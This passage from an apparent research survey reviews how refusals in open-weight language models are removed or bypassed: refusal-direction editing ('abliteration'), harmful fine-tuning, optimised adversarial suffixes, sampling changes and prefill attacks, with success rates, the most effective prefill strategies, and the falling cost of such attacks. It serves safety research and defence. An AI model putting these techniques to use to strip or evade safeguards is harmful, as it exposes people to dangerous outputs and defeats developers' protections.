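To preserve accuracy, the team had to spare the weights that the model also used for ordinary answers. When they removed the weights with the highest safety scores regardless of other uses, accuracy dropped to about 35%. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so much of what it uses to refuse has other uses too.

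Although refusals depend on so few weights, Wei and colleagues found that locking those weights helped against fine-tuning only when there were very few examples. Fine-tuning on 50 harmless examples gave 91% attack success whether they locked nothing or locked 48% of the weights (chosen for their importance to safety). They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original safety mechanism.

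An attacker can therefore break refusals at a few points, but this doesn't mean that refusals are stored only there. The evidence also comes from just two sizes of one 2023 model, and the team counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock refusal phrases. The result fits Arditi and colleagues' in that both teams could separate refusing from most of the model's other behavior.

### Is there only one direction?

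Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, argue that many directions inside a model control refusals. They used training methods, rather than comparisons of average activations, to search for directions that switch refusals on and off without disturbing harmless answers. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones, which are sets of directions fanning out from a point, in which every direction controls refusals.

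Directions in one cone could all act through the same mechanism, so the team also looked for directions that do not affect one another. Two directions at right angles can still affect each other through later layers. The team used a stricter test that accounted for this and still found several independent refusal directions.

Arditi and colleagues needed only one direction that was sufficient to remove refusals, and Wollschläger and colleagues found others that were also sufficient, some with fewer side effects. This is a good reason to reject the single direction as a full account of how models refuse, but not a reason to expect the attack to fail. It also suggests that protecting one direction would be a weak defense, because an attacker could use another.

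Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, partly reconcile the two views. They compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. Each kind had its own direction, and the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect on how often a model refused, and the choice of direction mostly changed the style of the refusal.

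Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. This ended most safety refusals, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the requests in the non-safety categories. An "uncensored" model may therefore still decline an incomplete request. The result may not hold for much larger models.

Evidence also suggests that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues in which jailbreaks suppressed the refusal, but the internal signal that the request was harmful remained. If that holds more widely, removing refusals doesn't remove the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

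The best evidence on very large models comes from *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), for which Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin edited 24 open models. They found refusals spread widely across layers, especially in models with around a trillion parameters. Standard methods still removed refusals about cybersecurity specifically from Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The type of safety training and the model's architecture most reliably predicted the edit's effect. All three researchers work for the company Cracken AI and argue that refusals get in the way of authorised security work, so they are not neutral about whether such edits are desirable.

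### Results on newer models

The developer of a popular automated editing tool says that removing directions works less and less well on the latest models. His replacement method adjusts each chosen matrix, without looking for a direction, so that its outputs for harmless requests stay the same and its outputs for harmful requests resemble them.

Young (2026) tested the claim on five pairs of older and newer models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*. He gave every method the same search budget and the same limit on how far the edit could shift the model's behaviour on harmless requests. An automatic judge then counted refusals on 972 harmful requests not used in the search. The table shows the share still refused. For the direction-based edits, it shows the best result among the three or four methods tried on each model.

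| Older model → newer model | Unedited | Best direction-based edit | Matrix-fitting edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B → Qwen3.8 27B | 76.8% → 89.9% | 3.9% → 14.0% | 6.1% → 40.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B → Gemma 4 31B | 88.3% → 89.3% | 45.2% → 40.4% | 26.6% → 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B → Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2% → 84.1% | 3.6% → 41.7% | 13.3% → 10.8% |
| Mistral Small (2024) → Mistral Small 3.2 | 55.7% → 73.6% | 3.7% → 4.0% | 4.9% → 4.2% |
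| Qwen2.5 7B → Qwen3.5 4B | 72.1% → 88.5% | 12.2% → 18.0% | 4.7% → 18.9% |

The newer models were not consistently harder to edit. Olmo 3.1 resisted direction-based edits fairly well but matrix fitting badly, and the reverse was true of Qwen3.8. A tester who tried only one method could easily have concluded that either model was robust. An attacker can try several methods and keep the best, and at least one method cut refusals to 18% or less on each of the five newer models.

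Individual cells in the table are less reliable. Young ran each method once on each of the larger models, and repeat runs on the two small models suggest that chance alone can easily move a result by 9 points. A public version of Qwen3.8 that someone else made with the same matrix-fitting method and default settings refused 26.4% of the requests, compared with 40.4% for Young's version. The increase for OLMo under direction-based edits was the only raw change between generations that stood out from this noise by both of Young's estimates. Nobody has checked the judge against human ratings of edited models either.

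A model may resist an edit because of its architecture rather than better safety training. Both Gemma models and both OLMo models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the running total, which restores some of the deleted direction. When Young corrected one editing method for this rescaling, refusals in the edited Gemma 4 fell by a further 19.9 points, but its average score on ability tests also fell by 21.4 points. Some researchers now train models specifically to withstand such edits.

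### What the edit can damage

Arditi and colleagues found little damage on standard tests. For the largest model in each family, scores on general knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by no more than 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell every time, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. The test's questions touch on conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to what models learn to refuse. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by training reduced this loss by 40% on average.

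Later and harder tests have found larger losses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested four models that write out their reasoning before answering. The models took tests of competition mathematics, graduate-level science and difficult reasoning before and after the edit. With two exceptions, the edited models did worse, typically by 5% to 30% of their original score.

The choice of tool also affects how much ability the model loses. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) reports that one automated tool lowered the school mathematics score of Yi-1.5-9B, a Chinese model, by 18.8 points, to 52.1%. A version made with a different tool scored 72.4%.

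Some changes would not show up in a test of ability. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) describes a decision task with nothing in it to refuse, and the original models never refused it in 10,800 decisions. After the edit, models from two families made more optimistic decisions, justified them at greater length and used fewer words expressing uncertainty. Their stated confidence rose in one family and fell in the other, which speaking more freely would not explain on its own.

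Fine-tuning can damage a model too, but it differs more clearly from removing a direction in that it can also teach the model new material. Removing a direction only exposes what the model could already do. In an experiment Young cites, such an edit raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, but the model's score on security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### How the method spread

According to Volkov, a good edited version of Llama 3 70B appeared publicly 20 days after the model's release in 2024. At the time, making one required someone who understood the internals of language models. In late 2025, the automated tool that Young tested could make such an edit with a single command.

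In May 2026, the *Financial Times* used this tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The newspaper also tested altered models with Alice, an AI safety company, and the models answered requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. The report, carried by the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, quotes Google calling abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Meta declined to comment.

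The tool's developer told the newspaper that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. All three figures are his own. The 90-minute figure, even if accurate, doesn't measure how good the altered model was.

Independent counts also show rapid growth. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026. The report also cites a finding by NCITE, a counter-terrorism research centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, that abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways.

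10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models altered by any method and 8,164 repackaged versions between January 2024 and March 2026. Most of the repackaged versions were compressed to run on ordinary computers. People published about 89 originals a month before the automated tool appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. An earlier survey, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face, with monthly additions rising from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025, so growth was well under way before the tool existed. The totals depend on what each team counts as a separate model.

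None of these totals measures harm. Many altered models are near-duplicates, and a download doesn't show what anyone did with the model. NPR's report mentions security researchers and police simulating possible attacks as legitimate users. It also mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models, and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous.

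Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged versions, so a hosting site could slow the supply of new copies by acting against a few accounts.

Users no longer need to run an altered model themselves. 10a Labs' September 2026 report describes a commercial AI service that sells access to uncensored models on its own servers, including one made with the automated tool. The company also commissioned a model whose maker combined fine-tuning with the removal of a direction, and it reports a refusal rate of 2.2%. The operator of a hosted model could in principle monitor requests, but this operator sells the absence of refusals as a feature.

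A pilot counter-terrorism benchmark from July 2026 gives some idea of how such models behave. It included two publicly available versions of models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across all 27 open and closed models tested, 57% of the nearly 2,500 graded answers were full refusals. The testers used a single request each time and no jailbreaks.

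## Attacks that leave the weights unchanged

An attacker can also get harmful answers from a model without changing its weights. These attacks differ in how much the attacker must control while the model is answering. Hand-written jailbreaks and optimised suffixes require control of only the prompt, although someone must first compute the suffixes using an open model's weights. Changing how answers are sampled requires control of the sampling settings, and a prefill requires control of the answer's first words. Anyone running a downloaded model controls all three.

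### Hand-written jailbreaks

The simplest jailbreaks word a request so that the model doesn't refuse it, usually by rephrasing or hiding the harmful purpose. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) mentions translating the request into languages with little training data and encoding it in unusual formats. Other jailbreaks set up a fictional scenario or tell the model to begin its answer by agreeing.

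In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested five closed models on 388 harmful requests, with and without the instruction to agree. The instruction raised the share of harmful answers from 8.0% to 13.1% for GPT-4 and from 1.8% to 5.7% for GPT-3.5. Two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 gave no harmful answers even with the instruction. On Pythia, a small open model, it worked almost every time.

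Better jailbreaks take more skill. Zou and colleagues describe them as laborious to write and brittle, and Struppek and colleagues note that they may need adapting for each new version of a model. But combining an automated attack with a little human effort can be very effective. When Zou and colleagues' automated method failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one, and the model then answered nearly all of them.

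### Suffixes found by automatic search

Zou and colleagues wanted to replace human ingenuity with computation. Their program adds a string of tokens, often meaningless to a reader, to the end of a request. It searches for the suffix s that makes the model most likely to open its answer by agreeing, which means making this quantity as small as possible:

L(s) = −log p(agreeing opening | request + s)

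Targeting the opening of a response is easier than targeting a whole harmful answer, because a request has many possible harmful answers and the attacker doesn't know which one the model is most likely to give. Zou and colleagues also found that a model that starts its response by agreeing usually goes on to comply. The target opening restates the request because the search might otherwise find a suffix that makes the model agree to something else.

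The search is difficult because text consists of separate tokens, which can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can be made slightly darker. But a program with access to the weights can calculate gradients, which estimate how much each possible replacement token would lower L. The program lists the most promising replacements at every position in the suffix, tests a random selection of them on the model, keeps the best one and repeats the process. An older method worked in much the same way but chose a single position in advance at each step. It succeeded on 45% of individual requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, compared with 56% for the newer method.

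The program can also look for one suffix that works on many requests, by adding up L over them. Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 others. It succeeded on 84% with Llama 2-7B-Chat and 98% with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model trained on ChatGPT's outputs. For Llama 2, the shared suffix did better than suffixes optimised separately for each request. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis later saw the same pattern and suggest that a suffix made for a single request can fit it too narrowly.

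When the team also summed L over several models, the resulting suffixes worked on models whose weights the team had never seen. The table gives the share of the 388 requests that succeeded on the closed models.

| Closed model | Plain request | Best single short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
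| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

In the last column, the attacker gets up to four tries. The PaLM 2 figures are even more lenient, because the team sampled eight answers per prompt and counted any success. The high rate for GPT-3.5 may be partly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, which would make the two models similar. Running the search for longer eventually made the suffixes transfer less well, as they became too specific to the open models. The attacks mostly failed against Claude 2. All five models are now old, but the experiment showed that attacks developed on open models can work on closed ones.

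The attack's strength on open models is less certain. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis collected five published success rates for it on Llama 2 7B, all measured on the same list of requests. They range from 23.7% to 88%. The search is partly random, and teams have run it in different ways. When Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran their own version on newer models, suffixes made for individual requests did about as well as no attack on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. Developers may have trained newer models against this well-known attack, but the two researchers also acknowledge that their program stops early when the search stops making progress, which may have weakened the attack.

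The researchers' own hybrid attack did much better, and in its most thorough form it succeeded on 71 of 100 requests to Llama 3.1 8B. It places the optimised string at the start of the model's answer instead of at the end of the prompt. Most of its advantage, though, came from aiming for a differently worded agreeing opening. When the researchers gave the ordinary suffix search the same target, it nearly caught up on Llama and Gemma. Some of the low scores for suffixes on newer models may therefore reflect a badly chosen target, since none of the three models tested naturally begins its answers with the stock phrase that most studies use.

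### Changing how answers are sampled

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and a separate step picks one of them. The person running the model decides how random that step is. One common setting, the temperature T, changes each probability p to

p^(1/T) / (sum of the same expression over all tokens)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged, and higher values bring them closer together. If a model starts with a refusal 99% of the time at T = 1, raising T to 2 increases the chance of it starting with something else from 1% to about 9%. Other settings control whether the least likely tokens are excluded.

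Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that varying a model's decoding settings and sampling repeatedly could be enough to get past refusals, with no clever wording and no calculation with the weights beyond running the model. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) repeated the attack on Llama 2-7B-Chat. The attack succeeded on 54.9% of the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues' 2023 fine-tuning study and 84.3% of the requests on Huang and colleagues' list.

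This attack is closely related to asking many times, and its results need the same caution. A high score shows that the model could already give harmful answers but rarely did because it usually refused.

### Writing the start of the answer

A chat model receives the conversation as one text, in which special markers show who is speaking. The model begins its answer after the marker that opens its turn. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words after that marker, and the model continues as if it had written them.

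Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023), in *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, gave the first demonstration on open models. They used a helper model without safety training to write an opening for each of 485 requests from AdvBench. Each opening expressed agreement to help and ended just as the requested content began, because the team expected that a model starting mid-sentence would be unlikely to switch to a refusal.

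An automatic judge rated none of Llama 2-7B-Chat's answers harmful without an attack, and 66% harmful with the prefills. One of the researchers rated the prefilled answers by hand and found 91% harmful, because the judge had often classified answers as refusals if they contained a few apologetic phrases, even when harmful content surrounded them. Prefills that simply agreed, without starting the answer, reached only 35% by the same hand rating. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was somewhat more resistant, at 51% by the automatic judge.

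Vega and colleagues noticed that getting a high-quality harmful answer was much harder than getting any harmful answer. Some successful attacks produced only very general information, and some of it may have been wrong. The researchers left it to others to measure the quality of the answers.

Small changes to a prefill can greatly change how often the attack works. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis tried three simple versions on 100 requests. The standard version worked on 61% of requests to Qwen3-8B, and a trivial formatting change raised this to 98%. At least one of the three versions worked on 99% of requests to Qwen3-8B, 90% to Llama 3.1 8B and 22% to Gemma 7B. Qwen had been the least likely of the three models to comply with plain requests, so its high refusal rate on those requests did not predict its resistance to prefilling.

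Gemma often began as the attacker wanted but then refused, sometimes in the middle of an incoherent sentence. The low score therefore reflects how the model behaves after the prefill, which developers can train. A defence that works against one opening may fail against another, so the two researchers recommend testing with a range of openings. *INSEP* (2026), a proposed defence against abliteration, follows this practice by training a model to refuse after any of 86 openings and testing it with others.

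Closed models are exposed too if their developers let customers write the start of an answer, as Anthropic did for Claude in 2024.

### Shallow alignment

Prefills, suffixes and sampling changes all steer a model away from its usual opening words. Qi and colleagues argue that these attacks all work because safety training changes the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

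The idea follows from how a model assigns a probability to a whole text. If x is a harmful request and h is a harmful answer made up of tokens h₁ to hₙ, then

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(h₂ … hₙ | x, h₁)

Training can make the harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the first factor. If the first factor falls from 0.5 to 0.001 while the second stays at 0.8, the probability of the whole answer drops from 0.4 to 0.0008, and the model looks safe in any ordinary test. An attacker who supplies h₁ leaves only the second factor, which is still 0.8.

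Ordinary safety training does little to change the second factor. The example answers people write don't start with dangerous instructions and then switch to a refusal. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers it produces itself, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it would have to recover from.

Qi and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The chat version of Llama 2 began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases, and Gemma began 96.7% of its answers with a single phrase.

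They then began the base models' answers with refusal phrases. These models have had no safety training. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests on its own, and to 2.1% when its answers began with the most effective phrase. For Gemma, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Both models had already learned during pretraining how a refusal normally continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by teaching them to start one.

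The team also gave the chat and base models the same harmful answers and measured how much their predictions differed at each token. The difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. When they prefilled the chat version of Llama 2 with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 20 tokens the figure was 56.1%, and with 40 it was barely higher.

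Fine-tuning fits the same account. When the team trained Llama 2-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the model's predictions changed most at the start of the answer, and attack success rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. When the training kept the probabilities of the first five tokens close to their original values, attack success reached only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary training. A company could use this method on its own fine-tuning service, but someone training a downloaded model has no reason to.

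The strongest evidence comes from Qi and colleagues' attempt to deepen the alignment of Llama 2-Chat. They trained it on 256 artificial examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. They added ordinary instructions to preserve the model's usefulness, which fell only slightly. If all three kinds of attack exploited shallow alignment, this training should have helped against each of them.

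| Attack on Llama 2-7B-Chat | Original model | After the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling changes, 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling changes, original list | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The prefill results are the least surprising, because the training examples closely resembled that attack. The improvement against suffixes and sampling changes is more informative, because the team had not trained against either. But suffixes still worked on almost a fifth of requests, so their success doesn't depend only on safety training being limited to the opening of a response. The deeper model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

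*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activations still distinguish harmful from harmless content far into an answer, and do so more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is strongest when researchers insert, partway through the text, the marker that opens the model's turn, and much weaker in the answer's own tokens. This suggests that a model continuing a harmful answer can still recognise harm, but that doing so doesn't change what it writes.

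Qi and colleagues (2024) measured only two small models, both now old. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but cites that study as support. Attacks on newer models are better evidence of how shallow current safety training is.

### The 2026 prefill study

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI published the largest test of prefills by far. They tried 23 strategies, most of them new, on 50 models from six providers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. Thirteen were base models, so only the other 37 had refusal training to bypass. None of the strategies depended on knowing how a particular model behaves.

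An "uncensored" version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote most of the prefills, five for each request and strategy. The team tested each model on 179 requests from ClearHarm, making up to 115 prefilled attempts per request, and compared these with 115 plain attempts. Two automatic judges graded the answers without seeing the prefills. One rated how much an answer would help with the harmful request, and the other gave a yes or no. An attempt counted as a success only if the first judge gave at least 4 out of 5 and the second agreed.

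The table shows the results for large recent models. A strategy succeeds on a request if any of its five versions does.

| Model | Plain request, 115 tries | Best single strategy, 5 tries | All strategies, 115 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 9% | 92% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 30% | 91% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7% | 87% | 97% |
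| GLM-4.7 | 16% | 74% | 96% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 1% | 32% | 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning prefilled | 1% | 17% | 25% |

Repeated attempts alone were enough to get DeepSeek-R1 to comply, so prefills could add little. Kimi K2 Thinking shows the effect of prefilling more clearly, because it consistently refused direct requests but complied with every request once the attacker could write the opening of its response.

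Some strategies worked far better than others. Averaged over six of these models, a general offer to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests, and an offer that named the topic succeeded on 47.1%. The three best strategies, which either appealed to some kind of authority or began the requested instructions, averaged between 67% and 74%. Prefills with scrambled or broken-up text did badly. A developer who tested only general offers to help would overestimate how well a model resists these attacks.

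Larger models were generally no safer. Without prefills, size seemed to help in the Llama 3.1 family, where 115 plain attempts succeeded on 93% of requests to the 8-billion-parameter model and 67% of requests to the 405-billion-parameter model. With prefills, the figures were 98% and 97%. In one group of Qwen3 reasoning models, the attack success rate rose with size, from 70% for the smallest to 84% for the largest.

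The result for Qwen3-Next Thinking depends heavily on how strict the grading is. The best strategy had a success rate of 88% under the first judge alone and 97% under the second alone, but only 32% when both had to count the same answer as harmful. For most of the other models, the combined score was much closer to the separate ones. Requiring agreement guards against false alarms but also excludes real successes that one judge misses. The team checked some answers by hand and found a few errors in both directions, but did not think these affected the overall pattern.

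All 50 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not cover the releases of 2026.

### Where reasoning models resist

Reasoning models write out their working before they give a final answer, so an attacker can prefill either part. Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the working. DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM-4.7 and the Qwen3 reasoning models typically produced the harmful content in the working, then often refused in the final answer. The researchers count these cases as successes because the content was usually well organised, often as numbered steps or runnable code, and someone running the model can read all of it despite the later refusal.

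By contrast, when the team prefilled the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the models mostly explained briefly why the request was not allowed and then refused. Even with all 23 strategies, only 25% of requests to gpt-oss-120b succeeded.

The attacker can, however, leave the reasoning empty and skip straight to the final answer. Without a prefill, this raised success on gpt-oss-120b from 1% to 30% over 115 tries, and adding prefills raised it to 100%. Much of the model's resistance thus seems to depend on reasoning about the request first. Skipping the reasoning was less useful against the newest Qwen models, which mostly kept reasoning despite the signal to stop.

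The team also wrote prefills for individual models, imitating how each one assessed the safety of borderline requests outside the test set. A single strategy of this kind reached 92% on gpt-oss-120b without skipping the reasoning. On Qwen3-Next Thinking it reached 55%, and 84% when the attacker also cut the reasoning short. The team did not spend long refining these prefills, so the lower scores from general strategies do not show the limit of what an attacker could achieve. Struppek and colleagues still see real progress in both models compared with earlier ones, on which almost any attack worked.

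### What prefilling does to the answers

An attack that leaves the weights unchanged can still make a model less capable. The team measured this by adding prefills to harmless test questions. On a set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally scored 96.2%, but it lost between 10 and 54 percentage points under almost every strategy that skipped its reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the average loss was 14.8 points. The prefill written for gpt-oss, which left the reasoning in place, lowered the two scores by only 4.8 and 4.1 points. Both Qwen3-Next models lost little or nothing on the mathematics problems under most strategies.

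The loss matters most for requests that require reasoning. Most requests in the study asked for general information, which a model may be able to recall without much reasoning. The study included no difficult technical requests, so it can't show how well a prefilled model would handle them.

Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilled models with abliterated versions of the same models. Given five tries per request, the abliterated versions complied about as often as the originals did under all the prefill strategies combined. The team then used GPT-5.2 to compare the highest-rated answer from each side for clarity, depth and completeness. The prefilled answer won 86.9% of these comparisons for gpt-oss-120b, but the abliterated version's answer won 85.8% and 92.2% for the two Qwen3-Next models. The specially written prefills narrowed the gap for the Thinking model.

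Struppek and colleagues call this comparison preliminary. They favoured longer answers when choosing which to compare, and a language model may rate an answer highly for detail that an expert would recognise as wrong. Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The researchers expect that most were, because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions, but the study had no experts in the harmful subjects to check that assumption.

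## What "cheap" means in these studies

Making a working model without refusals can involve paying for up to five things: computing time to make the change, training examples, skilled labour, hardware to run the altered model, and a check that the attack worked. Published prices usually cover one or two of these, and not always the same ones.

### What each figure counts

In 2023, Lermen and colleagues reported a budget of under $200 for data and a rented GPU. This seems to have covered all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat and also Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, so the cost per model was lower. The budget did not include the researchers' time, including the hours spent reading 886 answers.

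Volkov's 2024 figures for Llama 3 cover only GPU time. His figure of under $2.50 for 45 minutes on the 70B model holds if a GPU rents for less than about $3.30 an hour, which was a realistic price. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a study of an unrelated subject, gives Amazon's rate for a machine with eight A100s, the type of GPU Volkov used, as $21.96 an hour, or $2.74 per GPU. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) puts the newer H100 at around $2 an hour in December 2025.

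Amazon's machine comes with all eight GPUs, so the cost per GPU-hour depends on how many are in use. The training in the kernel study took 368.6 GPU-hours, which cost about $1,012 with all eight in use but would have cost $8,093 with only one. At the same rates, Volkov's 45 minutes would cost about $2 with all eight in use or about $16 with only one.

Two more recent figures don't involve changing weights. According to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania spent less than $50 testing DeepSeek-R1. They sent prompts and used software to grade the replies, so the $50 is the price of an evaluation. It apparently also covered testing rival companies' models.

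*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports how much of the attacker's time its attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took, but gives no dollar figure. Reusing a jailbreak that someone had posted for an earlier DeepSeek model took 15 minutes, writing one that claims special authority took 45, and developing a prefill took 150. The attacks used DeepSeek's own API and needed no hardware.

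| Year | Model | Attack or test | Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, up to 70B | Fine-tuning | Under $200 | Training data and GPU rental | Labour, running the model | Lermen and colleagues |
| 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | Under $0.50 | 5 minutes of GPU time | Data, labour, checking, running the model | Volkov |
| 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Fine-tuning | Under $2.50 | 45 minutes of GPU time | Data, labour, checking, running the model | Volkov |
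| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | Evaluation with harmful prompts | Under $50 | The test, with automatic grading | Any change to the weights | Capacity Media |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Two jailbreaks and a prefill | 15, 45 and 150 minutes | The attacker's time | API charges, the work of whoever wrote the public jailbreak | Struppek and colleagues |

### Why $200 to $2.50 is not an 80-fold fall

The $200 is a project budget and the $2.50 is a computing bill, so the 80-fold difference between them is not a like-for-like comparison. Volkov's attack also reused data that the $200 had paid for, at no cost to him.

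Few studies publish enough to show how much more a whole project costs than its main runs. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), an ordinary fine-tuning study, is an exception. Its researchers rented 109 GPU-hours for $88.60, including trial runs, set-up and follow-ups. The main experiment's training runs took 45.1 of those hours, or about $37 at the average rate. Reporting only those runs would have left out more than half of the rental bill, which itself excludes salaries.

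Data can make the difference much larger. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences*, training a small LoRA add-on for an 8-billion-parameter model took 42 seconds and cost about two cents. For another experiment, the researchers spent about $120 generating training data, but they left this out of their cost figures because they could reuse the data for other models. That is reasonable for a team that trained over 40,000 add-ons, but an attacker who starts without data has to pay for it or find it.

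Volkov's comparison in GPU-hours is a better guide to the trend because it uses a single unit. He estimates that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. But he compares models of similar ability, and much smaller models caught up with large ones over that period, so part of the drop comes from training smaller models. The 2022 figure is also an extrapolation from a 2023 project, Alpaca, which needed 24 GPU-hours to teach a 7B model to follow instructions. Volkov scaled that number up to a 65B model.

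Even so, the 70B attack of 2024 took far less time than the 13B attack of 2023, so the computing almost certainly became far cheaper. Volkov expected the cost to fall another two- to tenfold in 2025. That would hardly matter, because $2.50 is already too little to deter anyone who wants an unrestricted model.

By any accounting method, harmful fine-tuning of a finished model takes far less computing than developing the model. *Token Buncher* (2025) puts harmful fine-tuning at 1.00 to 1.83 GPU-hours. Training a comparable model to follow instructions, starting from a base model with no safety training, takes 500 to 2,560 GPU-hours. Producing the base model takes vastly more, and Volkov calculates over 116 GPU-years for Llama 65B. The developer's safety work also takes much longer to do than to undo. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), safety training took about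 ten hours on eight GPUs, and the harmful fine-tuning that followed took about three minutes.

### Labour and checking

When computing costs only a few dollars, labour is probably the largest expense. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the 150 minutes that Struppek and colleagues spent on their DeepSeek prefill would cost $125, 50 times Volkov's computing bill for Llama 3 70B. Struppek and colleagues say their attacks need no advanced expertise, but they attack models professionally, and a beginner might well need longer.

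Time is a useful measure where developers keep improving their defences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies says the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, though testers still broke every system. At the same assumed wage, the labour cost rose from about $8 to $350.

Software can reduce the skill an attacker needs. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), built for safety researchers, comes with 51 harmful requests and matching answers. It also searches for good training settings automatically, because small differences in settings can decide whether an attack defeats a safeguard designed to resist tampering. Finding those settings by hand would take an expert's time. 10a Labs also counted 178 malicious training datasets on Hugging Face alongside the altered models.

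Checking answers is cheap only when a program does it. Cisco's $50 paid for automatic grading, which shows whether a model complied but not whether its instructions would work. An attacker needs a specialist to judge that, and for some weapons a laboratory, and none of the prices in the table includes those costs. A criminal who lacks the expertise to check an answer runs the risk that it is wrong.

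### Whether bigger models cost more

The largest open models now have between one and three trillion parameters. Lermen and colleagues' figures work out to about one byte of memory per parameter at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. At 4 bits, a one-trillion-parameter model therefore needs at least 500 gigabytes, and a three-trillion-parameter model at least 1,500. With 80 gigabytes per GPU, the smaller model needs at least 7 GPUs and the larger at least 19, which in practice means one eight-GPU machine or three. At $2 per GPU-hour, renting them costs $16 an hour for the smaller model and $48 for the larger.

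These are minimums, since training and long conversations need memory beyond the weights.

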